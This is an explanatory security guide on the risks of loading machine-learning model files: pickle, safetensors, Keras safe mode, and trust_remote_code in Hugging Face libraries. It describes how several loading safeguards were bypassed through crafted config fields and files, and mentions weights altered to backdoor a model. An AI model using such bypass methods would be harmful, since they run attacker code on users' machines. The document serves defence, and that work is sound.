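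Repositories with pickle files accounted for about 2.1 billion downloads a month. This overstates how often people load pickle, because 1.7 billion of those downloads were from repositories that also offered safetensors, a format that stores only data, and users may have loaded that instead. The other 400 million were from pickle-only repositories, where users had no alternative unless they converted the model themselves.

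To check whether weights-only loading can handle these files, the researchers took the 1,500 most popular of the 4,553 pickle-only repositories and listed the functions and classes that each file named, without running the files. They could not download or analyse the models in 74 repositories. Under its default list, weights-only loading would refuse at least one model in 219 (15.4%) of the remaining 1,426 repositories. Those 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. Only 36 functions and classes caused all the refusals, and many came from major libraries such as NumPy and Transformers.

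About 85% of the sampled repositories would have worked under the default list, which is encouraging. The sample is weaker evidence about small, specialised models, which may use more unusual classes, and no evidence about private models inside companies.

The hub has since grown from over 1.8 million models in July 2025 to 2.7 million in April 2026, according to Applegate and Kellas, who still relied on the March 2025 survey for pickle's share of downloads. That share may have fallen, because the largest new language models usually come in data-only formats. However, people who adapt those models often publish their versions with an extra pickle file. Kellas and colleagues found such files, containing training settings, alongside adaptations of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1. Programs that use only the weights don't need to load these files.

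### Why libraries switch the protection off

A refusal rate of 15% creates a problem for maintainers of libraries built on PyTorch. A model that had worked for years could fail to load after an upgrade to version 2.6, and users would complain to the maintainers of the library that loads it. The maintainers can restore the old behaviour by adding `weights_only=False` to their code. Approving each missing class would keep the protection, but it takes longer, and the list of approved classes needs updating as the library changes.

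Models for the text-processing library flair need classes that are not on PyTorch's allowlist, so flair's loading function turns weights-only loading off. One of these models, `ner-english-fast`, finds the names of people, places and organisations in English text and has had over a million downloads. Hugging Face's scanner labels some of the functions in the model's file suspicious. Kellas and colleagues checked the file's operations and flair's source code by hand and concluded that the model was harmless, but few users would do that much work for every download.

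If the bank used this model to find company names in payment descriptions, its data scientist would call flair's loading function, not `torch.load` directly. Even the newest PyTorch, with protection on by default, would not protect her from this file. Setting `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` would override flair's setting, and the model would then fail to load. That failure is useful because the team would learn that they need to decide how to handle the file. They might approve the missing classes, choose another model or run this one on an isolated machine.

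Unsafe loading also persists in applications that people run as servers. On 30 November 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-140281* (2026) reported a critical flaw in GPT-SoVITS, a program that generates speech. Its `/set_model` endpoint deserialized data unsafely, and attackers could use it without logging in. There were no known attacks at the time.

### PickleBall: deriving the approved list from source code

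PyTorch uses the same list for every model, so the list is too short for flair and would become too permissive if PyTorch added every library's classes to it. PickleBall, the tool that Kellas and colleagues built, makes a separate list for each kind of model. It relies on the library's source code, which shows what the library's models can contain. The list for flair models can therefore leave out any function that no flair model needs.

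Before anyone loads a file, PickleBall analyses the library, starting from the class of the expected model. It builds one list of the functions and classes that a file may import, and a smaller list of the functions that the file may call.

1. Put the model's class in a queue.
2. Take the next class from the queue. If it has a `__reduce__` method, find the function that the method returns and add that function to both lists. Put the types of the function's arguments in the queue.
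3. If the class has no such method, add the class itself to the import list. Put its subclasses and the types of all its attributes in the queue.
4. Repeat until the queue is empty. No class enters the queue twice, so the procedure always ends.

In the small library described earlier, the class `Model` has only one attribute, a `Tensor`. `Model` has no `__reduce__` method, so PickleBall adds it to the import list and puts `Tensor` in the queue. `Tensor` has a `__reduce__` method, which returns the function that reads weights from a file. PickleBall adds this function to both lists. The function's argument is ordinary text, which needs no import, so the queue is empty and the policy is complete. The policy does not allow a file that names anything else, even `len`.

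To enforce the policy, PickleBall replaces Python's pickle module with its own version. When a file names an item that is not on the import list, the loader puts an inert stand-in on the stack and continues. PickleBall raises a security error only if something later tries to use the stand-in. This makes the loader tolerant of mistakes in the analysis. Python does not require programmers to declare each attribute's type, so PickleBall has to infer many types and misses some. Many of the missed items are left over from training and never used when the model makes predictions.

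The researchers tested PickleBall on 252 benign models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. They counted a benign model as a success only if it loaded, completed a prediction and gave the same result as it did without restrictions. With PickleBall, 201 benign models (79.8%) succeeded, compared with 157 (62.3%) with PyTorch's default list. Both blocked all 84 malicious models.

| Library | Benign models | Loaded by PyTorch's weights-only default | Loaded by PickleBall |
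|---|---|---|---|
| flair (text) | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote (audio) | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 (images) | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| YOLOv11 (images) | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| MeloTTS (speech) | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| The other 11 libraries | 149 | 149 | 149 |
| Total | 252 | 157 | 201 |

All of PickleBall's advantage comes from the first four libraries in the table. The default list was already enough for the other 11, and PickleBall did slightly worse on MeloTTS because two models load a second pickle file while running, which PickleBall's policy did not cover. The overall percentages depend heavily on the mix of models. YOLO models account for 44 of PickleBall's 51 failures, so the success rate would have been much higher with fewer of them. Those models failed because their files referred to the same classes by inconsistent names, which looks easier to fix than a failure to work out what a model needs.

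PickleBall's perfect score against malicious models deserves some caution because none of the 84 came from an attacker who knew about PickleBall and was trying to get around it. Scanners had already identified 82 of these models and pickle programs on Hugging Face, and the researchers made the other two to get past scanners. Still, the result shows that existing malicious files depend on functions that legitimate models don't need, which is good evidence for restricted loading in general.

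PickleBall increased loading time by 2.62% on average, with a median of 1.75%, or 0.42 milliseconds. The baseline was the version of pickle written in Python. Python normally uses a faster version written in C, so the percentage slowdown in practice would be larger. It would hardly matter for most uses because, judging from these figures, this stage of loading typically takes a few hundredths of a second even with the slower version. Producing a policy took a median of 14 seconds per library, and a team has to repeat it only when the library changes.

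The researchers first had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand, changing about 10 to 100 lines in each, because the analysis software did not support some newer Python features. It also could not analyse the parts of PyTorch written in C, so PickleBall uses PyTorch's own approved list for those. Kellas and colleagues suggest that library maintainers could generate a policy for each release and distribute it with the library. This would spare users the work and give maintainers an alternative to `weights_only=False`.

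PickleBall assumes that the library is genuine and that the user knows which library the model belongs to. Its threat model covers only code that runs through the pickle program, not altered weights that make a model misbehave on certain inputs, other code that comes with a model, or files designed to crash the loader. An attacker could alter the weights of the bank's fraud model so that it approves payments from one account. This would require no unusual function call, so neither PickleBall nor weights-only loading would detect it.

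An attacker might also combine approved functions in harmful ways. The models from sentence_transformers, a library for comparing texts, imported five functions and classes and called two of them, but PickleBall's policy for that library allowed 1,087 imports and 61 calls. Kellas and colleagues knew of no attack that used only permitted functions, but they did not rule one out for either their policies or PyTorch's list.

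## File formats that store only data

A data-only format doesn't need an approved list of functions, because the format has no instruction for calling a function. The best-known example for models is safetensors, which Hugging Face released in September 2022. A safetensors file stores named tensors and little else. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), safetensors is now the default format for distributing models on the company's hub. Its developers are also working with PyTorch's developers to use it inside PyTorch.

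### The layout of a safetensors file

The specification, *Crate safetensors* on the documentation site docs.rs, divides a file into these parts, in order:

1. **Header length.** Eight bytes contain the length of the header as a whole number, with the least significant byte first.
2. **Header.** This is text in JSON, a format for nested names and values. For each tensor it gives the type of number, the shape, and the offsets at which the tensor's data begins and ends.
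3. **Data.** The rest of the file contains the numbers, one tensor after another.

Suppose a tiny model has a 2 by 3 table of 32-bit floating-point numbers, called `w`, and a list of four 16-bit ones, called `b`. A 32-bit number takes 4 bytes, so `w` needs 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 bytes. A 16-bit number takes 2 bytes, so `b` needs 4 × 2 = 8. Offsets count from the start of the data, and the end offset is one past the tensor's last byte. The offsets are therefore 0 and 24 for `w`, and 24 and 32 for `b`. The complete header is:

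```
{"w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,3],"data_offsets":[0,24]},"b":{"dtype":"F16","shape":[4],"data_offsets":[24,32]}}
```

This text is 112 bytes long, so the file has 8 + 112 + 32 = 152 bytes.

| Position in the file | Contents |
|---|---|
| Bytes 0 to 7 | The number 112 |
| Bytes 8 to 119 | The header |
| Bytes 120 to 143 | The six numbers of `w` |
| Bytes 144 to 151 | The four numbers of `b` |

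To find a tensor in the file, a program adds 120 to the tensor's offsets. mmapped.blog's *Transposing tensor files* calls this cumbersome, but absolute positions would complicate writing the file, because they would depend on the length of the header, which depends on how many digits the positions have.

The official library writes the widest number types first and pads the header with spaces to a multiple of eight bytes, so that the numbers start at addresses a processor can read efficiently. A program can map the file into memory and use the numbers in place, without rebuilding any objects.

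Because the header comes first, a user can also inspect a model without downloading all of it. Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* demonstrates this with GPT-2, an early language model, by requesting the first eight bytes and then only the header. One entry describes 768 numbers of 32 bits each, with offsets 223,154,176 and 223,157,248. The offsets differ by 3,072 bytes, which matches 768 numbers of four bytes each.

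No part of the header names a function or class for the loader to use. The type must be one of 20 fixed codes, and the shape and offsets are whole numbers. An optional `__metadata__` entry can hold free text, such as the name of the library that wrote the file. Someone could put Python code there, but the loader would return it as text.

### What the loader checks

A file without code can still describe its contents incorrectly. If the header listed `w` as having a million numbers, for example, a program that relied on it might read far beyond the 24 bytes that are there. The official loader therefore checks the header before it gives a program access to any tensor. The table lists the main checks in the loader's source code (*tensor.rs* on docs.rs), each with a change to the 152-byte example that would make it fail.

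| Check | What it prevents | Change that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| The header has at most 100 million bytes | A file that exhausts memory or processing time with a huge header | A stated header length of 200 million |
| The header fits inside the file | Reading past the end of the file | A stated header length of 200 |
| The header is valid text and valid JSON | Errors from malformed input | A missing closing bracket |
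| Each tensor begins where the previous one ended | Overlapping tensors and hidden data in gaps | Offsets 20 and 28 for `b` |
| The shape and type match the number of bytes | Reading beyond a tensor's own data | Shape 2 by 4 for `w`, which needs 32 bytes |
| The size calculation stays within the computer's range | An enormous shape that appears small | Shape 2 by (2⁶³ + 3) for `w` |
| The last tensor ends where the file ends | Incomplete files, or a second file attached to the first | One extra byte at the end |

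The size calculation needs its own check because computers usually store whole numbers in 64 bits, and a result too large to fit can wrap around to a small one, like a car's mileage counter. For example, multiplying 2 by 2⁶³ + 3 gives 2⁶⁴ + 6, which would wrap around to 6. Six values at four bytes each take up 24 bytes, so without the check the false shape would seem to match the offsets.

The check for overlaps stops a small file from describing a much larger model. In one of the library's tests, ten tensors all refer to the same 16 bytes, and the loader must reject the file.

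The specification requires the header to start with an opening brace, but the developers have commented out the loader's check for this, so a header that starts with spaces still loads. This seems harmless, though other loaders may reject such a file.

### The independent audit

Before making safetensors their default, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI commissioned a review from the security firm Trail of Bits. In *Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023) report ten findings from two person-weeks of work in March 2023. They rated none as high severity, three as medium, three as low and three as informational, and left one unrated. Kellas and colleagues mention "independent security audits" in the plural, but both of their references concern this one review.

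The most notable finding was that the loader accepted extra data at the end of a file. An attacker could use this to make a polyglot, a file that is valid in two formats. One program might load it as a harmless safetensors model while another loaded it as a Keras model with a backdoor. The auditors built such files and hid them in their report, which is both a PDF and a ZIP archive. Hugging Face then added the check that the last tensor ends where the file ends.

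Another finding concerned headers that list the same tensor name twice. The official loader rejected them, but Python's standard JSON reader keeps the last entry and a popular reader for Go keeps the first, so the same file could load as different models in different programs. Hugging Face responded by improving the documentation, which helps only if developers of other readers follow it.

The auditors also found that the script for converting PyTorch files to safetensors loaded the PyTorch files with unrestricted pickle, so any malicious code in them would run on the machine doing the conversion. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation message to the script.

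By the end of April 2023, Hugging Face had resolved nine of the ten findings. The unresolved finding was that the library accepts tensors with no numbers in them. Hugging Face had tried to forbid these but reversed the change because PyTorch and other libraries produce them. The auditors also recommended replacing the JSON header with a custom binary one and putting a signature and version number at the start of each file. Safetensors files still have a JSON header and begin with its length.

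EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the auditors found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution, but acknowledges that nobody can prove the absence of flaws. The result is good evidence that the design is safe, because a loader has so little to do, but weaker evidence that today's code is. The audited version measured tensors in whole bytes, and the developers have since rewritten that calculation to support types as small as four bits.

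### Formats that store more than weights

A safetensors file contains a model's weights but not the calculation that uses them. The program that loads the file has to supply the calculation, as Hugging Face's Transformers library does for common language models. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says newer formats avoid pickle's problem either by storing only weights or by describing the model's processing steps as data. Including a description is more convenient because the model can run without its original source code, but it also gives whoever wrote the file some influence over what the program does.

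**GGUF**, released in August 2023, is popular for running language models on ordinary computers. As with safetensors, the program that loads the file supplies the model's calculations. A GGUF file also contains the model's settings, its vocabulary and often a chat template, so a user needs to download only one file. A chat template is a small program (see "Code and templates that accompany model weights").

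**ONNX** describes a model as a network of standard operations, such as matrix multiplication, so that a model from one library can run in another. An ONNX file can name separate files that hold its weights, and the loader must check that these names don't lead to unrelated files on the machine. A model may also require custom operations, whose code the user has to install separately.

**TorchScript** and TensorFlow's **SavedModel** format also store the calculation, and both include operations that read and write files. In older versions of PyTorch, TorchScript files could get around weights-only loading. Kellas and colleagues write that SavedModel and ONNX permit operations that attackers could abuse in certain settings, though they knew of no real attacks.

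scikit-learn, a library for methods such as decision trees, needs a different solution because many of its models aren't just sets of tensors. People usually save them with pickle or the related joblib format. A safer option is skops, which saves a model as a ZIP archive containing a JSON description and arrays of numbers. The description names Python types, and the loader rejects any type that isn't on its built-in list or approved by the user. Skops is therefore a form of restricted loading and has the same difficulty: deciding which types to approve. A team can also convert many scikit-learn models to ONNX.

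| Format | Can loading run code by design? | What else the file can do | Protection by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| safetensors | No | Carry free text | The official loader's checks on sizes and offsets |
| GGUF | No | Carry settings and a chat template | Depends on the program that reads it |
| ONNX | No | Define operations, name other files | Depends on the program that runs it |
| Keras `.keras` | Yes, with safe mode off | Name Python classes and functions, refer to other models | Safe mode |
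| Keras H5 (older) | Yes | Name Python classes and functions | Safe mode, but ignored before version 3.11.3 |
| TorchScript | Yes | Define operations, including file access | `torch.load` protects users since PyTorch 2.6, but TorchScript's own loader does not restrict operations |
| SavedModel | Yes, through TensorFlow operations | Define operations, including file access | None against harmful operations |
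| skops | Only through permitted types | Name Python types | A list of trusted types |

The bank's fraud model might well be a set of scikit-learn decision trees. If so, ONNX would probably suit it best, because Triton can serve ONNX models directly, without loading Python objects.

### Keras's safe mode and its bypasses

Keras, a library for building neural networks, shows the difference between a format without code and a setting that is supposed to block code. A `.keras` file is a ZIP archive that contains the model's weights and a description of its layers, `config.json`. Keras rebuilds the model by creating each layer from the class name and arguments in `config.json`. The code for most layers comes with the library, but a Lambda layer runs a Python function written by the model's author, and the file can contain that function as compiled code.

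Safe mode, which is on by default, blocks such functions from loading. In version 3.8.0, Keras checked for them by looking for items in the description labelled `__lambda__`, and stopped with an error if it found one.

Keras's safe mode did not cover functions that were already on the user's machine. CIRCL's *ghsa-48g7-3x6r-xfhp* (2025), a copy of an advisory published that March, explains that an attacker could edit `config.json` to name any Python function and its arguments, and Keras would call it during loading (CVE-2025-1550). The file needed no code of its own, so safe mode did not block it. Keras 3.9 fixed the flaw by accepting functions only from Keras and a few related packages.

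A researcher at JFrog then found that a malicious model could misuse a Keras function that downloads files from the internet. OSV's *GHSA-c9rc-mg46-23w3* (2025) describes how the model could supply the address and the destination, and so overwrite files on the user's machine, such as the one that lists who may log in remotely (CVE-2025-8747). The attack used only permitted functions, and Keras's developers had made it easier by approving whole packages instead of individual functions. Restricted pickle loading is also open to attacks that use only permitted functions.

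Another Keras function turns safe mode off. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-9906* (2025), a model file could call it early in loading, and Keras would then accept a Lambda layer later in the same file. Version 3.11.0 fixed both this flaw and the download flaw.

Keras also silently ignored safe mode when loading files in the older H5 format, and ran any code they contained (CVE-2025-9905). Its documentation did state that the setting applied only to the newer format. OSV's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025) describes an informal survey of several of the reporting researcher's colleagues, all security specialists. None of them expected Keras to ignore the setting, even after reading the documentation. The survey was small, but ordinary data scientists would hardly do better. Version 3.11.3 contains the fix.

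The security firm HiddenLayer reported another flaw to Keras's developers on 30 July 2025, and the developers published a fix two weeks later. HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2025), released in October, demonstrates the flaw with safe mode on.

More bypasses followed in 2026. In April, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1462* (2026) reported that a `.keras` file could make Keras 3.13.0 load a separate SavedModel chosen by the attacker. The attacker's code ran when somebody used the model, so a test that only loaded it would not have revealed the problem. In July, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12481* (2026) described a bypass affecting programs that rebuild a single layer instead of loading a whole model. These programs could leave safe mode unset, which Keras 3.14.0 treated as off.

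Each patch closed one route, but Keras still has to create the objects that a file names, and safe mode has to detect every harmful combination. The safetensors loader never creates such objects, so it has no equivalent setting to bypass. Safe mode is still worth leaving on because it blocks the simplest attacks. The advisory for the first of these flaws gave loading models only from trusted sources as a workaround, and after so many bypasses this remains sensible advice for `.keras` files in general.

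### When the program reading the file is at fault

A file that contains only data can still be dangerous if the program reading it has a bug. Many programs that read these files are written in C or C++, where a mistake about the size of some data can let a file overwrite other parts of the program's memory. An attacker can sometimes use this to run their own code.

According to *Supply Chain Risk*, a post on a security forum (Crypto_Miner_Watch_Pat, 2026), a specially made GGUF file could cause SGLang, an inference server for language models, to run operating system commands (CVE-2026-5760). The post gives a severity of 9.8 out of 10 and attributes the flaw to the server's failure to sanitise text from the file's metadata. A forum post is weak evidence about the exact cause. If the post is right, the GGUF file contained only data, and the server turned some of that data into a command.

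Safetensors readers have had problems too, although the known cases are outside the official library. *safetensors-cpp (syoyo) heap-buffer-overflow READ in csafetensors_get_tensor_data PoC*, a report on Hugging Face, describes a 75-byte file that exploits a flaw in a separate reader written in C. The header declares a tensor of one million 32-bit numbers, which would need 4,000,000 bytes, but the offsets cover only 4 bytes. The function that returns the tensor's data does not compare the shape with the offsets, so a program that relies on the shape will read memory unrelated to the file. The official loader would reject the file.

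Another researcher's report, *fastsafetensors header DoS*, concerns an optional, faster loader for vLLM and SGLang. A file of about 80 bytes with an invalid number type crashes the loader before it reads any tensor. The file can only cause a crash, but on a shared inference server that would interrupt everyone's work. Both reports come from individual researchers and neither cites a CVE, so they deserve less confidence than the official advisories.

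A program that avoids executing pickle can still mishandle a pickle file. stable-diffusion.cpp, a C++ program that runs image-generating models, has its own reader for PyTorch's pickle-based files. OSV's *CVE-2026-47750* (2026) describes how a malicious file could make this reader write past the end of its allocated memory, and lists a severity of 7.8. OSV's *CVE-2026-47748* (2026) reports that the reader did not consistently check how much of the file was left before reading more.

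Some harmful files make a program try to reserve too much memory. Corgea's *Keras vulnerable to DoS via Malicious .keras Model* describes a file that declares a table with 50 million rows and 50 million columns. Keras crashes when it tries to reserve 8.88 pebibytes (about ten million gigabytes) for the table. The official safetensors loader prevents this by comparing declared sizes with the file's actual length.

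These are implementation vulnerabilities, so updates can fix them. Operators can reduce the risk further by using the official safetensors library. It is written in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors, and the auditors rated its memory safety as strong. Fewer people have tested less common file readers against malicious files, though such a reader may be faster or fit a particular program better.

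### What conversion to a data-only format loses

Converting a pickle file to safetensors keeps the weights and discards most of the rest. If the original file contained a complete model object, the team now needs the source code that defines the network and has to keep it compatible with the weights. Any other data must be stored separately. For example, a plain JSON file can hold the step number and learning rate needed to resume training. Publishers who store such extras in pickle, or who leave the old pickle file next to the converted one for compatibility, reintroduce the risk that loading a file can run malicious code.

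Converting a model to safetensors can also lose relationships between tensors. Many language models use the same table of numbers to read words and to produce them. In a PyTorch file, two names can refer to one copy of this table. Safetensors doesn't allow tensors to overlap, so the converter has to either store the table twice or drop one of the names, which the loading code must then restore. The format also requires each tensor's numbers to be packed together, according to docs.rs' *Safetensors*. If a tensor in memory consists of every second column of a larger table, the converter has to copy those columns into a separate block.

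Converting a model to ONNX takes more work because the converter also has to translate the calculation. If the model uses an operation that ONNX lacks, the conversion fails or the team has to write a custom operation. The converted model may also give slightly different results because a different program does the arithmetic. Kellas and colleagues cite such compatibility problems as one reason pickle is still so common.

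When a Keras model has a Lambda layer, the code for that layer's function is part of the model. The team can move the function into its own source code as a named layer, which colleagues can review like any other program. The model file then needs to store only the layer's weights and settings.

### Altered weights

No file format can show whether the weights are the ones the model's creator intended. Suppose the first number of `w` in the 152-byte example is 0.5. Changing byte 123 from 63 to 191 turns it into −0.5. The header, shapes and file length stay the same, so the altered file passes all the loader's checks. An attacker could rig the bank's fraud model in the same way by changing thousands of weights.

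The loader accepts floating-point values that are obviously wrong, including infinity and "not a number", the result of an invalid calculation such as zero divided by zero. One such value can spread through a model and make its output useless. The auditors pointed this out, and Hugging Face documented the behaviour without changing it.

Attackers can target the services that convert models to safetensors. Hugging Face runs one for models on its hub, and HiddenLayer investigated how an attacker could hijack it. Someone who controlled such a service could return a valid safetensors file with altered weights, and users might trust that file more than the original because of its format.

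Safetensors has no built-in signature that would reveal a change to the file. A publisher can provide a checksum, a short value calculated from the whole file, which will almost certainly differ if even one bit has changed. The checksum helps only if users get it from somewhere the attacker can't alter, and it can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the model when the publisher calculated the checksum.

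## Code and templates that accompany model weights

Besides the weights, a model's repository usually contains a configuration file, a tokenizer (which splits text into the units a language model reads) and a chat template. Some repositories also include Python source code. Loading weights in the safetensors format does not run any code, but other files in the same repository can still introduce code that runs.

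Suppose the bank wants a language model to sort customers' messages about disputed payments, and a data scientist finds one on Hugging Face with safetensors weights. According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, the company's Transformers library loads the safetensors version whenever a repository has one. That protects her from malicious pickle instructions, but she still has to consider the other files in the repository.

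### How a configuration file leads to Python code

Transformers includes source code for many kinds of model. When a program calls `from_pretrained` with the name of a repository, the library downloads `config.json`, finds out which kind of model it describes and normally builds that model with its own code. Researchers who invent a new kind of model can put the source code in their repository instead. They then add an entry called `auto_map` to `config.json`, which links the library's loading functions to classes in the repository's Python files, as Hugging Face's *Customizing models* explains. For the bank's model it might look like this:

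```
"auto_map": {"AutoModel": "modeling_disputes.DisputeModel"}
```

Transformers has to import `modeling_disputes.py` to build the model, and importing a Python file executes it. This happens before the library reads any weights, so storing them in a safe format does not prevent it.

The `trust_remote_code` flag controls whether Transformers may run Python files that accompany a model. It is off by default, so Transformers asks for permission or stops with an error when a model needs those files. If the programmer sets the flag to `True`, the library downloads the files and runs them with all the permissions of the person or server loading the model. The library does not sandbox the code, and the flag cannot allow only some of the files.

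With `trust_remote_code` off, a team can't use models that depend on code shipped with the model. Some of these models become available later, when Transformers adds their architecture. A team that needs one sooner has to read its code before running it.

### Pinning a reviewed revision

Reading the code helps only if the library later runs the same code. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* gives `main`, a repository's principal branch, as the default for the `revision` setting. The publisher can change that branch at any time, and so can anyone who steals the publisher's password. A data scientist who reads the files on Monday and loads the model on Tuesday may therefore run code she has never seen.

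The setting also accepts a tag or a commit hash, the identifier that the version control system Git calculates for each saved state of a repository. A publisher can move a branch or a tag to different files, but different files produce a different hash. The data scientist should therefore copy the full hash of the version she reviewed:

```
AutoModel.from_pretrained("publisher/disputes",
    trust_remote_code=True, revision="<full commit hash>")
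```

When the publisher releases an update, the user can review the changes and then replace the pinned commit hash. Pinning doesn't make the original code safe, and it doesn't lock the versions of other Python packages that the code imports. An `auto_map` entry can also name a file in a different repository. Transformers has a separate setting, `code_revision`, for pinning that repository.

Zafran Labs, a security company's research group, found that some loading functions in the Transformers library read the configuration from one commit but fetched the Python files from the newest one. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) explains that a publisher whose code users already trusted could briefly insert malicious code and then remove it. The library printed a warning about the new files but ran them anyway. Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged the flaw.

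### How the consent check failed in 2026

In 2026, researchers published several ways to make code from a model's repository run during loading even when `trust_remote_code=False` is set. Security policies often treat this setting as a guarantee that no such code runs. The table gives the versions each method affects.

| CVE | Library | What went wrong | Affected versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
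| CVE-2026-4372 | Transformers | A configuration field could name a package of code to run | 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, if the `kernels` package is installed | 5.3.0 |
| CVE-2026-5241 | Transformers | A model's configuration could switch the flag on | 4.53.0 until the fix | 5.5.0 |
| CVE-2026-44513 | Diffusers | Three ways of loading a model avoided the check | Before 0.38.0 | 0.38.0 |
| CVE-2026-44827 | Diffusers | The check and the loader looked for different files | Before 0.38.0 | 0.38.0 |
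| CVE-2026-45804 | Diffusers | Files could change after the check | Before 0.38.0 | 0.38.0 |
| CVE-2026-80047 | Transformers | The library saved a Python file before asking for consent, but did not run it | 4.57.0 to 5.16.1 | Later than 5.16.1 |

**Transformers.** The first flaw in the table arose because the library copied every field in `config.json` into its own settings, including private fields that only its own code should set. One of these fields selects the implementation of attention, the calculation a language model uses to relate words to one another. Transformers can download such implementations, called kernels, from the hub as Python packages. A malicious `config.json` could therefore name an attacker's package, and the library would download and run it without checking the flag.

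Pluto Security, which discovered the flaw, reports in *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* that Hugging Face had already guarded the public version of this setting but not the private one. Version 5.3.0 ignores the private field in downloaded files and requires the remote code flag for kernels from outside Hugging Face's `kernels-community` organisation. Pluto Security would have preferred a list of permitted fields, since the developers may not think of every dangerous field to block. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected, but Pluto Security traced the vulnerable code to a change in 4.56.0.

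Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of the affected versions during the 27 weeks before the fix. This figure overstates the exposure because the attack also needed the optional `kernels` package, which had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period. Automated systems download the same package repeatedly, so neither figure is a count of people.

The fix came out on 4 March, ten days after the report, but the CVE did not appear until 24 May. An organisation that upgrades only when it sees a CVE would have waited 81 days longer than necessary. Until the CVE appeared, the only public notice was one line in the release notes that mentioned a security vulnerability but not its severity. Nearly three months after the fix, affected versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

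In June, OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) described a more direct failure in how Transformers loads LightGlue, a model for matching points between two images. LightGlue contains a second model that Transformers loads separately. When loading it, the library took the value of `trust_remote_code` from the downloaded `config.json`, so an attacker could allow remote code to run even if the user had explicitly refused. OSV lists only version 5.2.0 as affected, while Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5241* dates the flaw to 4.53.0 and the fix to 5.5.0. A team that had upgraded to 5.3.0 because of the kernel flaw would still have been vulnerable.

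**Diffusers** is a Hugging Face library that runs models that generate images, video and audio. A repository can include a custom pipeline, which is Python code that coordinates the parts of such a model. Before version 0.38.0, Diffusers checked the remote code flag only in the function that downloads a repository, not in the later code that imported Python files.

The maintainers' advisory, OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026), lists three ways of avoiding the check, which share the identifier CVE-2026-44513:

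- A user could load a model from one repository and a custom pipeline from another. The library looked for custom code in the model's repository and then ran the code from the other.
- A user could load a model from a local folder with a custom pipeline from the hub. The library did not call the download function for the model, so the check never happened.
- A user could load a local folder that contained Python files for parts of the model. Again, the library skipped the check.

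In the first two cases the user had to name the attacker's pipeline, which makes an accident less likely. The last case needed only a folder that someone had downloaded earlier, and many organisations download models once and then load them from their own storage.

Debian's *CVE-2026-44827* describes a loader that could run a file its security check did not look for. If the user did not request a custom pipeline, the loader converted Python's `None` to text and looked for a file called `None.py`. An attacker could add that file to an otherwise ordinary repository and have the loader run it.

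The remaining Diffusers flaw arose because the library downloaded and checked the configuration, then downloaded the rest of the repository in a separate request. An attacker who changed the repository between the two requests could add code after the check. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2446* (2026) puts the gap at about half a second, and Zaban and Shani measured about 0.3 seconds. Targeting a particular victim would be very difficult, but an attacker who kept changing a popular repository might compromise a few of the many people downloading it. Pinning a commit hash prevents this attack because both requests then fetch the same version.

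Hugging Face released version 0.38.0 on 30 April, and Zaban and Shani published their account on 27 July. The maintainers moved the check for CVE-2026-44513 into the function that loads every custom Python file, whether from the hub or a local folder. This design is stronger than checking each route separately.

**Files saved before consent.** CVE-2026-80047 concerns a Transformers function that loads custom code for generating text. The function saved a repository's Python file in a local cache before asking for consent, according to *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026), a note from CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. If the user refused, the file did not run but stayed on the disk. CERT/CC warns that if programs reuse the cache, the old file might run during a later load that the user trusts.

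OSV rates this flaw 7.8 out of 10, the same as CVE-2026-4372, but only CVE-2026-4372 runs an attacker's code directly. The kernel flaw deserves attention first.

CERT/CC's note of 1 September listed versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 as affected and reported that no patch was available. Another copy of CERT/CC's text lists 4.57.0 to 5.16.1, which matches OSV's record *CVE-2026-80047* (2026), last modified on 28 October. Version 5.17.0 is outside both ranges. An upgrade may leave saved files in `~/.cache/huggingface/modules`, so teams that used an older version should also inspect or clear that directory.

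The same function treated local folders as trusted and ran their code without requiring the `trust_remote_code` flag. SemanticDiff's *Require `trust_remote_code` to run a local-directory `custom_generate`* records the change that removed this exception.

Leaving the remote code flag off is still worthwhile because it stops the ordinary attack, in which `auto_map` points to a malicious file. Given these failures, though, an organisation shouldn't rely on that setting alone to protect a machine that holds passwords from a stranger's repository.

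### Dataset loading scripts

Hugging Face's Datasets library once ran Python loading scripts by default, which provided a similar way to execute code. These scripts downloaded the raw files, unpacked them and arranged them as rows, so publishers could support almost any file layout.

From version 2.20.0 of Hugging Face's `datasets` library, users had to set `trust_remote_code=True` to load a dataset that has a loading script. Version 4.0.0, released in July 2025, removed support for these scripts, even with that flag. Publishers now have to provide the data in a format that the library can read directly, such as CSV or Parquet (a compact format for tables).

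Removing support for dataset loading scripts protects users better than asking for consent, because users can no longer grant permission by mistake. However, older datasets that rely on these scripts stop loading until someone converts them. Converting each dataset once on an isolated machine is safer than installing an old version of the library, which would allow the scripts to run again.

Other software that processes datasets can still have code execution flaws. In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, the attackers first gained access to the company's systems through a malicious dataset (see "Isolating the workloads that must still run untrusted code").

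### How chat templates work

A language model reads one continuous text, but a chat application stores a conversation as a list of messages, each labelled with its sender. A chat template converts this list into text for the model. It typically goes through the messages in order, puts a marker before each one to show whether it comes from the user, the model or the application's instructions, and ends with a marker where the model should begin its answer. Models learn particular markers during training and may work badly with different ones, so publishers distribute the template with the weights.

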